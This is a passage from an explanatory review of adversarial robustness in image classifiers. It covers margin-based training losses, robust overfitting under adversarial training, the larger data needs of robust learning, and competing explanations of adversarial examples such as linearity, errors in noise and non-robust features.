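With a gap of 2 and a gradient of dual norm 4, the estimated margin r is 0.5. The loss adds a penalty of max(0, γ − r), where γ is the target margin. An image with r = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.5 if γ is 1, and none if γ is 0.4. A misclassified image has a negative r, so its penalty is larger than γ.

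Calculating how the weights affect the gradient in the denominator would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. In the rescaled ReLU network, doubling all the logits changes the ratio from 2/4 to 4/8, which is no improvement, but if the 4 is held fixed, the margin appears to double. Training can therefore keep increasing the logits without moving the boundary.

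### Penalties on gradients and curvature

A related approach penalises the length of the gradient, so that scores change slowly around each training image. By the linear formula, halving the gradient doubles the margin if the logit gap stays the same. Shrinking all the weights would shrink the gradient and the gap by the same factor and leave the margin unchanged, so the penalty increases the margin only if the ordinary loss keeps the gap large.

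In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) review such methods and note that a penalty applied only at the training images is often too local. The scores can be flat at an image but steep right next to it, which shortens the real margin and can also mask gradients. They add that limiting the Lipschitz constant everywhere in input space avoids this problem but often reduces accuracy, and they conclude that neither approach had yet produced strong robustness.

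Penalising curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, makes the linear estimate of the margin more reliable, because the estimate fails when the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. In a ReLU network the scores are exactly linear within small regions, so a curvature penalty has to compare gradients at separate points. Croce and colleagues instead enlarged the linear region around each image until it contained the nearest boundary point. The linearised margin is exact inside that region, so training can increase it reliably. Ding and colleagues note that this method had improved robustness only to small perturbations.

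Low curvature doesn't guarantee a large margin either, because a flat but tilted boundary can still pass very close to the data.

### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues' own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works at the boundary instead of at the image. For each training image:

1. If the network misclassifies the image, apply the ordinary loss.
2. If it classifies the image correctly, run PGD with an initial budget to find a promising direction.
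3. Search along that direction, halving the interval each time, for the point where the correct class ties with its rivals. The distance to this point is the estimated margin.
4. If the estimate is at least a chosen maximum, d_max, leave the image alone.
5. Otherwise, change the weights so as to lower the loss at the boundary point, and repeat with the new boundary.

The last step lengthens the margin because it turns a tie at the boundary into a correct prediction. Suppose the score gap at distance t along the attack direction is 2 − 4t, so the boundary is at t = 0.5. If an update raises the gap at that point from 0 to 0.4 without changing the slope, the boundary moves to t = 0.6. Ding and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions with a single nearest boundary point, the update that lengthens the margin fastest is in exactly the direction that lowers the loss at that point.

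Scaling up the logits doesn't help satisfy the loss here, because the gap between them is zero at the boundary and stays zero however much they are scaled. Training has to move the boundary instead.

The maximum d_max stops training from increasing the margin of images that are already far enough from the decision boundary. Standard adversarial training uses the same budget ε for every image, which can be too small for some and too large for others. MMA training uses each image's current margin instead. Ding and colleagues report that it matched the best adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a carefully chosen ε.

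The method's weak point is the search in steps 2 and 3, which can miss the nearest boundary point. The method may then push the boundary away in one direction while a closer boundary point remains in another.

### Comparing margin losses under a stronger attack

Xu and colleagues' method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), builds on both approaches. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took it apart to see which components matter. They started with Elsayed and colleagues' loss, in a simplified form that considers only the strongest rival class, and tested several of DyART's additions:

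- A burn-in period trains the network normally before the margin loss begins.
- An exponential penalty gives shorter margins more weight and ignores misclassified images.
- FAB, the attack that looks for the smallest successful change, replaces the linear estimate of the margin.
- A soft boundary replaces the highest rival score with a smooth combination of all the rival scores, which reduces computation.

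DyART also calculates more accurately how the weights affect the margin, instead of treating the denominator as fixed. Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack and one of its components, APGD-CE, a refined form of PGD that follows the gradient of the usual loss. For each method, the table gives the version with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE.

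| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed and colleagues' loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
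| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

A version of Elsayed and colleagues' loss has the highest accuracy under APGD-CE alone, at 49%, but AutoAttack reduces this to almost zero. Nearly every image that this network classified correctly therefore had a margin of 8/255 or less. The margins may still have grown, but by too little to matter at this budget.

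Inflated logits could mask the gradient that APGD-CE follows, which would explain the difference between the attacks. Brooks and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates the gradient of the margin more accurately.

The experiment supports that conclusion only by elimination. Nobody added the more accurate gradient to the simple loss on its own, or removed it from an otherwise complete DyART. The benefit of the exponential penalty is also uncertain. It didn't help at a weight of 25, and the large improvement came when the weight rose to 1,000, which Brooks and colleagues didn't try with the simpler penalty.

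DyART improved robustness to AutoAttack but reduced clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. The attack still succeeded on 54% of the images that the network classified correctly. Brooks and colleagues isolated the loss function by leaving out two other parts of Xu and colleagues' full method, which averages the weights over training and adds 10 million generated images.

### Can regularisation work without reducing overfitting?

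A regulariser can increase the margin even when there is no overfitting to reduce. In Melamed and colleagues' two-layer network, an ℓ2 penalty does this by shrinking the leftover weights. In their experiment with 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, the unregularised network's decision boundary ran close to the plane, whereas the boundary with ℓ2 regularisation was almost perpendicular to it.

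Zhang and colleagues' explanation of SAM doesn't depend on overfitting either. They analyse a linear classifier with one feature that usually matches the label and that small attacks can't alter, and many others that are each weakly related to the label and easy to alter. If the first feature is right 90% of the time and the others average +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label, with a variance of 1, the most accurate classifier gives the first about 11 times as much weight as each of the others. Adversarial training against changes of up to 0.05 doubles that ratio, and SAM increases it by less. The calculation uses the whole distribution of inputs instead of a training sample, so there is no sampling noise to fit. SAM makes the classifier more robust by making it rely relatively more on the feature that small attacks can't alter.

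Researchers could separate these mechanisms from overfitting by varying the amount of training data. If a regulariser works by stopping the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training data, its benefit should shrink as correctly labelled data become abundant. The closest existing test is Kindermans and Staats's experiment on curves, in which training with pixel noise made the network far more robust even though clean data were abundant. Nobody has run the equivalent test for weight decay or SAM.

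## Why does adversarial training overfit as well?

Adversarial training increases margins far more than weight decay or SAM, but it also causes a kind of overfitting that is rare in ordinary training. After a certain point, further training makes the network more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the worst permitted change to each input:

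min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run PGD on the current network to raise the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice is 10 steps of 2/255.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping their original labels.
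4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. TRADES, the variant that Sanyal and colleagues also tested, adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for how much an attack can change the predicted probabilities.

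For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, the best ℓ∞ attack lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, so the inner maximum is exactly

log(1 + exp(−[y·(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁]))

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), a budget of 0.5 lowers the score from 7 to 3.5. The expression in square brackets is positive exactly when the classifier is right and the margin exceeds ε. A network that correctly classifies every point within ε of a training image also has a margin of at least ε at that image. PGD can miss the worst point, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee such a margin. The objective also doesn't require the boundary to be far from images outside the training set.

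### Robust accuracy peaks and then falls

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

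The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and on unattacked images, both at the most robust point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, same point | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
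| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from training a published network for longer, and its final robust accuracy fluctuated by about 9 points. Under ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy fell less on the other three datasets, by between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

Robust accuracy can also decline without a sudden drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, it began to fall before any drop. On CIFAR-10, smoother schedules led to the same decline from a lower peak. Larger networks also declined, although their robust accuracy was higher both at its peak and at the end of training.

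Early stopping recovers the lost accuracy, and Rice and colleagues found that it matched virtually all the gains reported for newer training methods. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, while plain adversarial training with the same architecture and attack reached 57.7% when they stopped it at its best point. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy gives an unfair advantage, so they also chose it by accuracy on 1,000 images held out from the training set. For a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best point.

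### Margins that shrink only on new images

Adversarial training is the clearest case in which overfitting, in the ordinary sense, shortens margins. The network's performance improves on the training data but worsens on new data, and this performance is measured by counting the margins longer than ε.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points lower than for attacked training images. Judging by PGD attacks, nearly every training image had a margin above the budget, but fewer than half of the test images did. Mickisch and colleagues found no such difference in ordinary networks.

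The decline in robustness also appears under AutoAttack, so masked gradients don't explain it. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the network at its most robust point with the network at the end of training. AutoAttack's success rate on correctly classified test images rose from 43% to 51%, so by the end at least half of those images had margins of 8/255 or less. Accuracy on unattacked images rose by one percentage point over the same period, so ordinary test error didn't reveal the overfitting. Defenders of the overfitting account argue that the same may happen in ordinary training.

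Robust overfitting doesn't explain why ordinary networks have short margins, however. An adversarially trained network that has overfitted still classifies more than 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary network classifies almost none correctly under the same perturbation limit. Stopping training when robust test accuracy peaks still leaves many test images open to attack, so the later decline accounts for only part of the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training.

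### Robust learning needs more examples

A training set can be large enough for accurate classification but too small for robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in a simple model with two classes. An unknown vector θ of length √d is the centre of one class, and −θ is the centre of the other. Each input is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each of the d dimensions, where σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). For ℓ∞ budgets that are a fixed fraction of a typical coordinate of θ, up to a quarter, they show that:

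- one training example is enough for an error of at most 1% on unattacked inputs;
- a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for an adversarial error of at most 1%;
- with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error of nearly 50%, as bad as always predicting the same class.

At a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

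A worked example shows where √d comes from. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, with the signs of the negative class reversed. After one example, each weight is 1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. When the classifier multiplies the weights by a new input and adds up the results, the noise terms mostly cancel, so the score favors the correct class by about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier mislabels fewer than one new input in 10,000.

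An attacker can exploit every weight, including the ones that are mostly noise. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who changes each input coordinate by 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200 and reverses about half of the predictions. Averaging two examples cuts the adversarial error to about 7%, and averaging four cuts it below 0.1%.

With n examples, the noise in each weight is about σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by roughly ε·d·σ/√n. To keep this drop below the typical score of d, n has to exceed about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. With 100 million dimensions and σ = 50, one example is enough without an attack, but resisting the attack takes more than 100.

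The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm because it depends only on what can be inferred from the training data. Given a few examples, the best estimate z of the centre has small coordinates. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the positive class and add it to every input of the negative class. For someone who knows only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

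The classifier trained on a single example fits noise in that example, which hardly affects its accuracy but makes its margins very small. This supports the overfitting explanation, although no regulariser could fix the problem with so little data.

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which each coordinate is 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning, as it is for ordinary learning. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why adversarial training reaches about 90% robust accuracy there with little overfitting. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

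Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in similar models, more training data can widen the difference in ordinary test error between robust and standard classifiers.

### Labels that are too certain

Dong and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that the network memorises labels that are too certain for some attacked images. Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to one class. A picture of a cat that looks slightly like a dog may look even more like one after an attack, yet its label still tells the network to be certain that it is a cat. Dong and colleagues regard such labels as a form of noise, even when the original label is right. (MMA training avoids part of this problem by not attacking every image with the same budget.)

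As evidence, they found that robust overfitting didn't occur when the perturbation budget was small enough to keep attacked images close to the originals. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by difficulty, measured as each network's loss under attack. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.85, which means they ordered about 92% of image pairs the same way. An image's difficulty therefore depends largely on the image itself rather than on the training run.

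Neither observation proves that memorising hard images causes the decline. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a small budget also reduces the number of examples needed, so a shortage of data would explain the first result equally well. The agreement between networks shows that some images are consistently hard, but not that fitting them reduces accuracy on other images.

Adversarially trained networks can memorise wrong labels. Dong and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to train a network on completely random CIFAR-10 labels, and the network predicted those labels for nearly 100% of the training images even under attack. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels, apparently because its gradients were unstable. Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also failed to fit some mislabelled images.

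### Softer labels and averaged weights

If overconfident labels cause robust overfitting, softening them should reduce it. Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. Suppose there are two classes and the average for a cat image is 60% cat. Raising the prediction from 60% to 100% would lower the ordinary loss by 0.51, but at full strength the penalty would rise by 30 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 9.6. Late in training, the combined loss therefore does little to push the network towards certainty about hard images.

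They compared this with several other remedies on a ResNet-18. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the labelled class to the others. Self-adaptive training mixes the labels with the network's own predictions. Another method trains the network on another network's probabilities, which is called distillation, and averages its weights over the course of training. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects examples with apparently clean labels for the other to train on. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

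| Training method | Best point | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 41.8% | 5.9 points |
| Label smoothing | 49.0% | 44.4% | 4.6 points |
| Co-teaching | 49.6% | 48.5% | 1.1 points |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2% | 49.7% | 0.5 points |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.4% | 49.8% | 0.6 points |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 1.0 points |

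The last three methods almost eliminate the decline and finish about 8 points above plain adversarial training. However, they finish only 2 to 3 points above plain adversarial training stopped at its best point. Most of their benefit therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting, and the networks remain vulnerable even when they don't overfit.

### Extra and generated images

Rice and colleagues found that standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. They tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, cutout (which hides part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). At the end of training, robust accuracy was between 45% and 51%, compared with 53% for early stopping. Only extra data did better. When they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy reached 59.8% at its best point, although it varied widely from epoch to epoch.

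The extra images don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected loss under attack into two parts. One depends on whether predictions are accurate, and the other on whether they stay the same when inputs change slightly. A learner can reduce the second part using unlabeled images.

Researchers now generate the extra images with other neural networks. In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. It classified 93.68% of unattacked test images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, so attacks succeeded on about 21% of the images it normally got right. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Rice and colleagues' network on RobustBench classified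 53.42% of attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues also used TRADES, label smoothing, weight averaging and a much larger network, so the difference isn't due to data alone.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Two RobustBench entries use the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10. The 2021 entry added 100 million generated images and reached 63.38%. The 2023 entry added only 20 million, from a better generator, and reached 67.31%.

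Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million generated images, mostly showing each image only once. The networks had little opportunity to memorise individual images, yet their robust accuracy remained far below their clean accuracy. Extrapolating from these networks, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

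A small study estimated that people also classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack changes the rest so much that the original label no longer fits. A different answer on those images lowers a network's robust accuracy even though it may be reasonable, and neither more data nor less overfitting would change that.

### When overfitting under attack is benign

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly without losing robustness on new data, under certain conditions on the quality of the data, the separation between classes and the size of the allowed perturbations. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that training would find them.

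*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training process of a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the patches. Earlier work had proved that benign overfitting can occur under adversarial training in linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

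In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal, which is one of two perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, depending on the class. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The attacker may change every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

With N training examples, the theorem distinguishes two cases, leaving out constants:

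- If τ is at most ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, N·SNR² has to be at least a constant. Attention then learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training.
- If τ is larger but still below a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, N·SNR² has to be at least a constant divided by the target training loss. Attention stays almost uniform, so the transformer behaves like a linear model and takes longer to train.

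The quantity N·SNR² compares how strongly training reinforces the network's responses to signal and noise. Each of the N examples reinforces the response to the signals in proportion to ‖μ‖², while each noise patch occurs in only one example, which reinforces the response to that patch in proportion to σ²d. Reaching a value of 5 takes 20 examples at an SNR of 0.5 and 500 at an SNR of 0.1.

In both cases, the loss on attacked training data falls to its target, and the adversarial error on new data is at most

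exp(−C · (‖μ‖ − τ)² / σ²)

where C is a constant. The bound gets worse as the attack removes more of the signal. Zhang and colleagues prove that once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%. In fact, a change of about 0.71·‖μ‖ can already move either signal to the midpoint between them, where no classifier can tell the classes apart.

The theorem also requires d to be much larger than N, a small learning rate and small initial weights. All the labels in the model are correct, so the network overfits by memorising noise in the images.

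Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples and a budget of 5% of the signal's length. As predicted, robust test accuracy rose from low to high roughly where N·SNR² passed a constant. They found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they had added random noise to the images to control the signal-to-noise ratio, so these experiments don't show whether ordinary images meet the theorem's condition. Overfitting was clearly not benign in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Under this theory, there may have been too few training images for the strength of the signal, or the budget may have been too large a fraction of the signal.

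## What explanations other than overfitting are there?

Kindermans and Staats trained their curve classifier on 66 million correctly labelled images, so it had little opportunity to fit quirks of individual images, yet tiny pixel changes still fooled it. Something besides overfitting probably brought the decision boundary close to those images. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which could occur alongside overfitting in the same network.

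### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If an attacker moves each of n input values by ε in whichever direction helps, and the average size of a weight is m, a linear classifier's score changes by

ε · m · n

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights with an average size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every colour value by 8/255. Each change shifts the score by about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together shift it by about 0.96. The ℓ∞ size of the attack is 8/255 however many values the image has.

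Designers build neural networks from components that behave almost linearly because these make training easier, although the networks aren't linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method relies on this near-linearity when it calculates one gradient and takes a single step. Changing each MNIST pixel by up to a quarter of its range, the method raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

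Goodfellow and colleagues' main objection to the overfitting explanation is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks trained on separate data. Accidental patterns differ from sample to sample, so two networks that overfit different samples have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Under the linear explanation, both networks learn similar weights because they learn the same real patterns, so an attack in the same direction works against both.

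To test this, they attacked the maxout network and gave the resulting images to the linear classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The test varied the kind of classifier but not the training set, so accidental patterns in the shared data could still explain some of the agreement.

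"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the averaged predictions of twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. If those choices caused each network's vulnerability, averaging should have removed most of it. But an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%. This is evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from the randomness of individual training runs, though all twelve networks could have overfitted to the same chance patterns in their shared training data.

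Tanay and Griffin reply that the score an attack must overcome also grows with the size of the image. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the original image's score and the attack's effect both grow in proportion to n, so the ratio between them stays constant.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51. They added a little random noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each.

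| Image size | Test error | ℓ2 change that fools the SVM on 99% of images | Average change per pixel (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 2.7% | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 200 × 200 | 2.7% | 31 | 0.16 |

The last column is the ℓ2 change divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The attack had to change each pixel by about as much as before, and the changes looked equally visible.

Enlarging an image adds pixels but almost no new information, because the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. Other kinds of extra dimension can make attacks easier. If each input value adds to the score of a natural image with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. Quadrupling the number of values then doubles a typical score but quadruples the effect of an attack. The curve classifier also became easier to attack at a higher resolution. Tanay and Griffin's result shows that a large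 number of dimensions isn't enough to make a classifier fragile, but it doesn't rule out that the number of dimensions can contribute.

They add that adversarial examples for linear classifiers look different from those for deep networks. The change that makes a linear SVM classify a 3 as a 7 is easy to see and resembles the average 7 minus the average 3, whereas the noise that fools GoogLeNet is faint.

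*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of linearity on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of input space, by finding where a straight line passes from one region to the next. Images and their fast gradient sign versions lay in different regions, and lines towards the adversarial versions crossed significantly more borders between regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. However, a score can still rise almost steadily along a line that crosses many borders if the score's slope changes little at each one, so the finding is stronger evidence against exact linearity than against approximate linearity.

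The linear explanation predicts that an attacker can find a successful change with a single gradient and that similar directions will work for many images and networks. Overfitting that bends the boundary around individual training images gives no reason to expect either. But overfitting by tilting is compatible with the linear explanation, because the hard-margin SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on corrupted images was both linear and overfitted. Small changes added up because the SVM was linear, and they were enough to change its classification because fitting the corrupted images had tilted its weights.

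### Errors in random noise

A network that makes occasional mistakes on noisy images should also have adversarial examples, according to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They consider Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to every input value. If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies determines the margin exactly:

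1. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters. This part has a standard deviation of σ, whatever the number of dimensions.
2. A noisy copy crosses the boundary if this part exceeds the ℓ2 margin m. The probability of that is μ = Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.
3. Solving for the margin gives m = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the margin is about 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17, which is shorter than the margin. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its typical length is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, about 24 times the margin.

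The formula also shows how little the margin grows when a network gets better at handling noise. The table keeps σ at 0.1.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the margin.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images came close to fitting the formula, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicted.

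The predicted distance can also be too large. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which gave a predicted distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. A targeted attack found that boundary 0.189 away. An untargeted attack found an error in another class 0.024 away, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, but it limits the median distance to an error from the noisy copies, not the distance from the original image. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum, and the networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to it.

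The formula also helps to explain why training on noise sometimes fails. Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel of their MNIST training images, but the network still misclassified 86.2% of images under a fast gradient sign attack of the same ℓ∞ size. If the boundary is flat and the network misclassifies one noisy image in a million, the formula gives an ℓ2 margin of only about 1.2. The attack has an ℓ2 length of up to 7, so noise training would have to reduce the error rate on noisy images much further to stop the attack.

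In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that this account doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise. Overfitting could be part of the answer. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Its training accuracy did not generalize to new images, even though each training image came with fresh noise.

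The noise account is therefore compatible with overfitting. Its distinctive prediction is that the error rate in noise and the margin change together, whatever caused the errors. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it resisted small attacks better without handling noise better. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary being far from flat.

### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to change

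Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a faint checkerboard pattern that changed each pixel by 1/255, and every photograph of a dog contained the reverse pattern. People wouldn't notice, but a network could use the pattern to classify new photographs perfectly. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 2/255 could replace one pattern with the other and make the network misclassify the photograph, even though the network hadn't overfitted to its training sample.

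Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image collections contain many such patterns. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means the feature is positively correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

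The most accurate classifier may have to rely on a non-robust feature. Suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed measurements:

- The first averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The second averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

A classifier that uses only the first measurement has an error of about 16%, and the class averages are a distance of 1 from its boundary. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. It gives the second measurement 40 times as much weight as the first and has an error of 1.3%, but the class averages are 0.125 from its boundary. These weights come from the exact distribution, not a training sample, so overfitting can't be the reason the boundary is closer. Tanay and Griffin's SVM tilted towards low-variance directions to fit corrupted images, but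 here such a tilt improves predictions.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels all looked wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they always took the next class on the list, so that every cat got the label "deer".
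3. They used PGD to change the image until the first network predicted the target class. On CIFAR-10, the change had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, or just over 2/255 per colour value if spread evenly.
4. They gave the changed image the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unchanged test images with their correct labels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the unchanged test images.

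| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The new networks never saw a cat labelled "cat" unless that class happened to be chosen at random, yet they classified many new cats correctly. In the third row, a network that relied on what people see would have learned to call every cat a deer and scored close to zero. The actual network in that row must have learned at least partly from the perturbations.

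Ilyas and colleagues use this result to dispute Tanay and Griffin's claim that adversarial examples come from overfitting. If the perturbations contained only chance patterns in the training sample, a network that learned from them would do no better than guessing on new images. The network did do better, so at least some of the perturbations contain patterns that also hold for new images. Regularisation that only stops a network from fitting chance patterns wouldn't stop it from learning these.

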